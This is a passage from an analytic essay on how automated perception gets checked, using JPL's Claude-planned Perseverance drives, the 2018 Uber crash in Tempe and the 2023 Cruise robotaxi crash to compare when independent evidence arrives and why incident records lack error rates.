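In December 2025, JPL let a vision-language model plan two of Perseverance's drives. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers gave one of Anthropic's Claude models high-resolution pictures from an orbiter and data on terrain slope. The model identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then proposed a continuous path of waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover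 and verified more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

JPL's account mentions no corrections. The only available description of them is Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, which reports that the engineers made only minor changes. Anthropic has an interest in how well its model did. At one point the path ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level photographs, which the model had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

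This perceptual shortfall was small, but it shows that the ground-level camera was the check that worked. The model had reviewed and revised its own waypoints before anyone else saw them, but it could not have detected what the orbital pictures didn't show. The simulation could test whether the commands suited the rover and the mapped terrain, but it presumably had no information about the ripples beyond what was in its map. The camera had a different viewpoint, so it acted as a second sensor with a different null space.

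The two accounts do not fully agree. JPL states that the model used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, while Anthropic states that it lacked the ground-level photographs. JPL also says the route was made without input from human route planners, but the annotated map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the rover's drivers planned the start of the 10 December drive, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead.

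The rover's self-driving software could also choose its own path, but only within the "keep-in zones" marked on the map. The animation in NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* illustrates how the rover built its own height map as it drove and compared possible routes within these zones. The safe arrival therefore reflects the model's plan, the drivers' changes and the rover's own steering. It shows that the ground the rover crossed was passable, but not that the model had described the rest of the terrain correctly.

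### Two road crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Few perceptual errors have left such a detailed record, though the crash does not show how well current cars detect what is around them.

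*Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, reports that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the system classified her as a vehicle but did not register that she was moving. Over the next few seconds, the car's laser scanner (lidar) detected her repeatedly, and the system switched its classification between car, bicycle and "other", starting to track her afresh with each change.

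A system needs at least two positions of the same object to calculate where it is going. Each time this system reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions and had to start again with one. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, but the system did not detect that the woman was moving into the car's path.

*Blind Spot* attributes the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk, which the system used as a cue for recognising pedestrians in the road. This fits Gregory's second assumption closely. People on a road are usually at crossings, and the system applied that regularity to a woman who was not. The first assumption fits less well, because the sensors had detected her repeatedly and the system failed to use that evidence, as with the dog's fifth leg.

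Perception was also only part of the cause. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, states that the system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but that the car's automatic braking was off. There was somebody with independent access to the scene, too. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the board's web summary, notes that an operator sat in the driver's seat and that street lamps lit the road. She could have checked the car's interpretation by looking, if she had been watching closely enough in those few seconds. (Drivers may come to rely on a machine just as the radiologists did.)

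In the second crash, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car.

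According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the pedestrian fell out of the lidar's view after the impact, and the taxi mistook the frontal collision for one from the side. Instead of staying where it was, it tried to pull over to the kerb and moved about 6 metres at roughly 12 kilometres an hour with the woman trapped underneath. Fox Business adds that the taxi had also misjudged its position, since it was already in the lane beside the kerb.

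The kind of collision mattered because, according to the recall notice Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software chose its response partly by where on the car the impact had occurred. In many cases it pulled the car out of traffic, which is sensible after most crashes. Cruise warned in the notice that this response could go wrong after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. An engineered rule could fail here in the same way as a learned one, so the case supports the second assumption but does not show that training caused the failure.

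People learned what had happened from evidence outside the car's interpretation. According to The Autopian's timeline, taken from a report on the incident, the first impact was at 9:29 pm. Three minutes later, the taxi sent Cruise a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Contractors reached the scene at 10:17, and one of them noticed traces of blood and skin on the road, which showed that the car had moved after the impact.

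### Never checkable, or not checkable in time

Gregory's planet rules out checking altogether. In the field cases, somebody could usually check, but often too late.

| Case | Who checked | Independent record | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity's last flight | JPL engineers | Photographs taken after the crash | Six days for the damage, almost 11 months for the likely cause |
| Predicted wheel slip | Chiu and colleagues | Measured slip | Once the rover had crossed the ground |
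| Route planned from orbit | Rover drivers | Ground-level photographs | Before the drive |
| Tempe crash | NTSB | The victim and the scene, set against the car's log | About two months for the first findings |
| Cruise crash | Contractors, then Exponent | Traces on the road | From 48 minutes after the impact; technical review in under four months |

Let $t_d$ be the last moment at which a decision can still change, and $t_v$ the moment when an independent record reaches someone able to act on it. A user can check an interpretation in time if

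$$t_v\le t_d$$

For an interpretation that nobody can ever check, $t_v$ is infinite. Of the cases in the table, only the route planned from orbit could be checked in time. In the others, $t_v$ was finite but too late, by months for the helicopter and by less than an hour for the taxi.

A check that comes too late needs different remedies from one that is missing. One is to postpone the decision. Anthropic says a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so a question and its answer take at least forty. A rover can usually stop and wait that long, but a descending helicopter cannot. The Cruise taxi could have stayed still until a person had looked underneath, although a car that stops in traffic after every bump creates other dangers. Another remedy is to add a sensor, such as one that covers the area beneath a car, so that the record is available sooner.

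Checks made after an accident also help later users. Cruise filed its recall on 7 November, as a letter from NHTSA confirms, 36 days after the crash. But a regulator can use evidence such as the traces on the road only if it knows about them. Cruise acknowledges that California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the department, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

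Some interpretations in these records will probably never be checked. If a network rates a sand ripple as dangerous and the rover goes around it, nobody learns whether the ripple would have held. If the network wrongly rates ground as safe, the mistake shows when the rover drives onto it, sometimes disastrously. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Engineers who learn only from ground a rover has crossed will therefore find false reassurances more easily than false alarms. The opposite is true in cancer screening, where doctors investigate the alarms.

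Even so, the fifth assumption is less secure on Mars than Gregory's thought experiment suggests. The people on Earth knew the ground only through machines, but an orbiter, a rover's cameras and its wheels each gave them partial information with different weaknesses.

### Selected cases and missing denominators

None of these records gives an error rate, which would require counting both the machine's errors and its opportunities to make them. Accident reports omit errors that cause no accident, such as when a car briefly classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle but doesn't hit her. The NTSB studied the Tempe crash because somebody died. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the board then learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, including one in which a car hit a post beside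 a bicycle lane. Arizona's authorities had not been collecting such information. Most of the 37 were minor rear-end collisions, so the count doesn't show how often the cars misperceived something.

Published successes are a selected sample too. JPL publicised the December drives as the first of their kind, and people had checked them beforehand, so those 456 metres of driving cannot be used to estimate how often such a model would lead a rover into sand.

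Ingenuity's flight record is unusually complete, but a simple crash rate would still mislead. One destructive crash in 72 flights is a rate of 1.4 per cent. The last three flights ended in a rough landing, an emergency landing and the crash, so the risk of a crash on a seventy-third flight over the same ripples would surely have been much higher.
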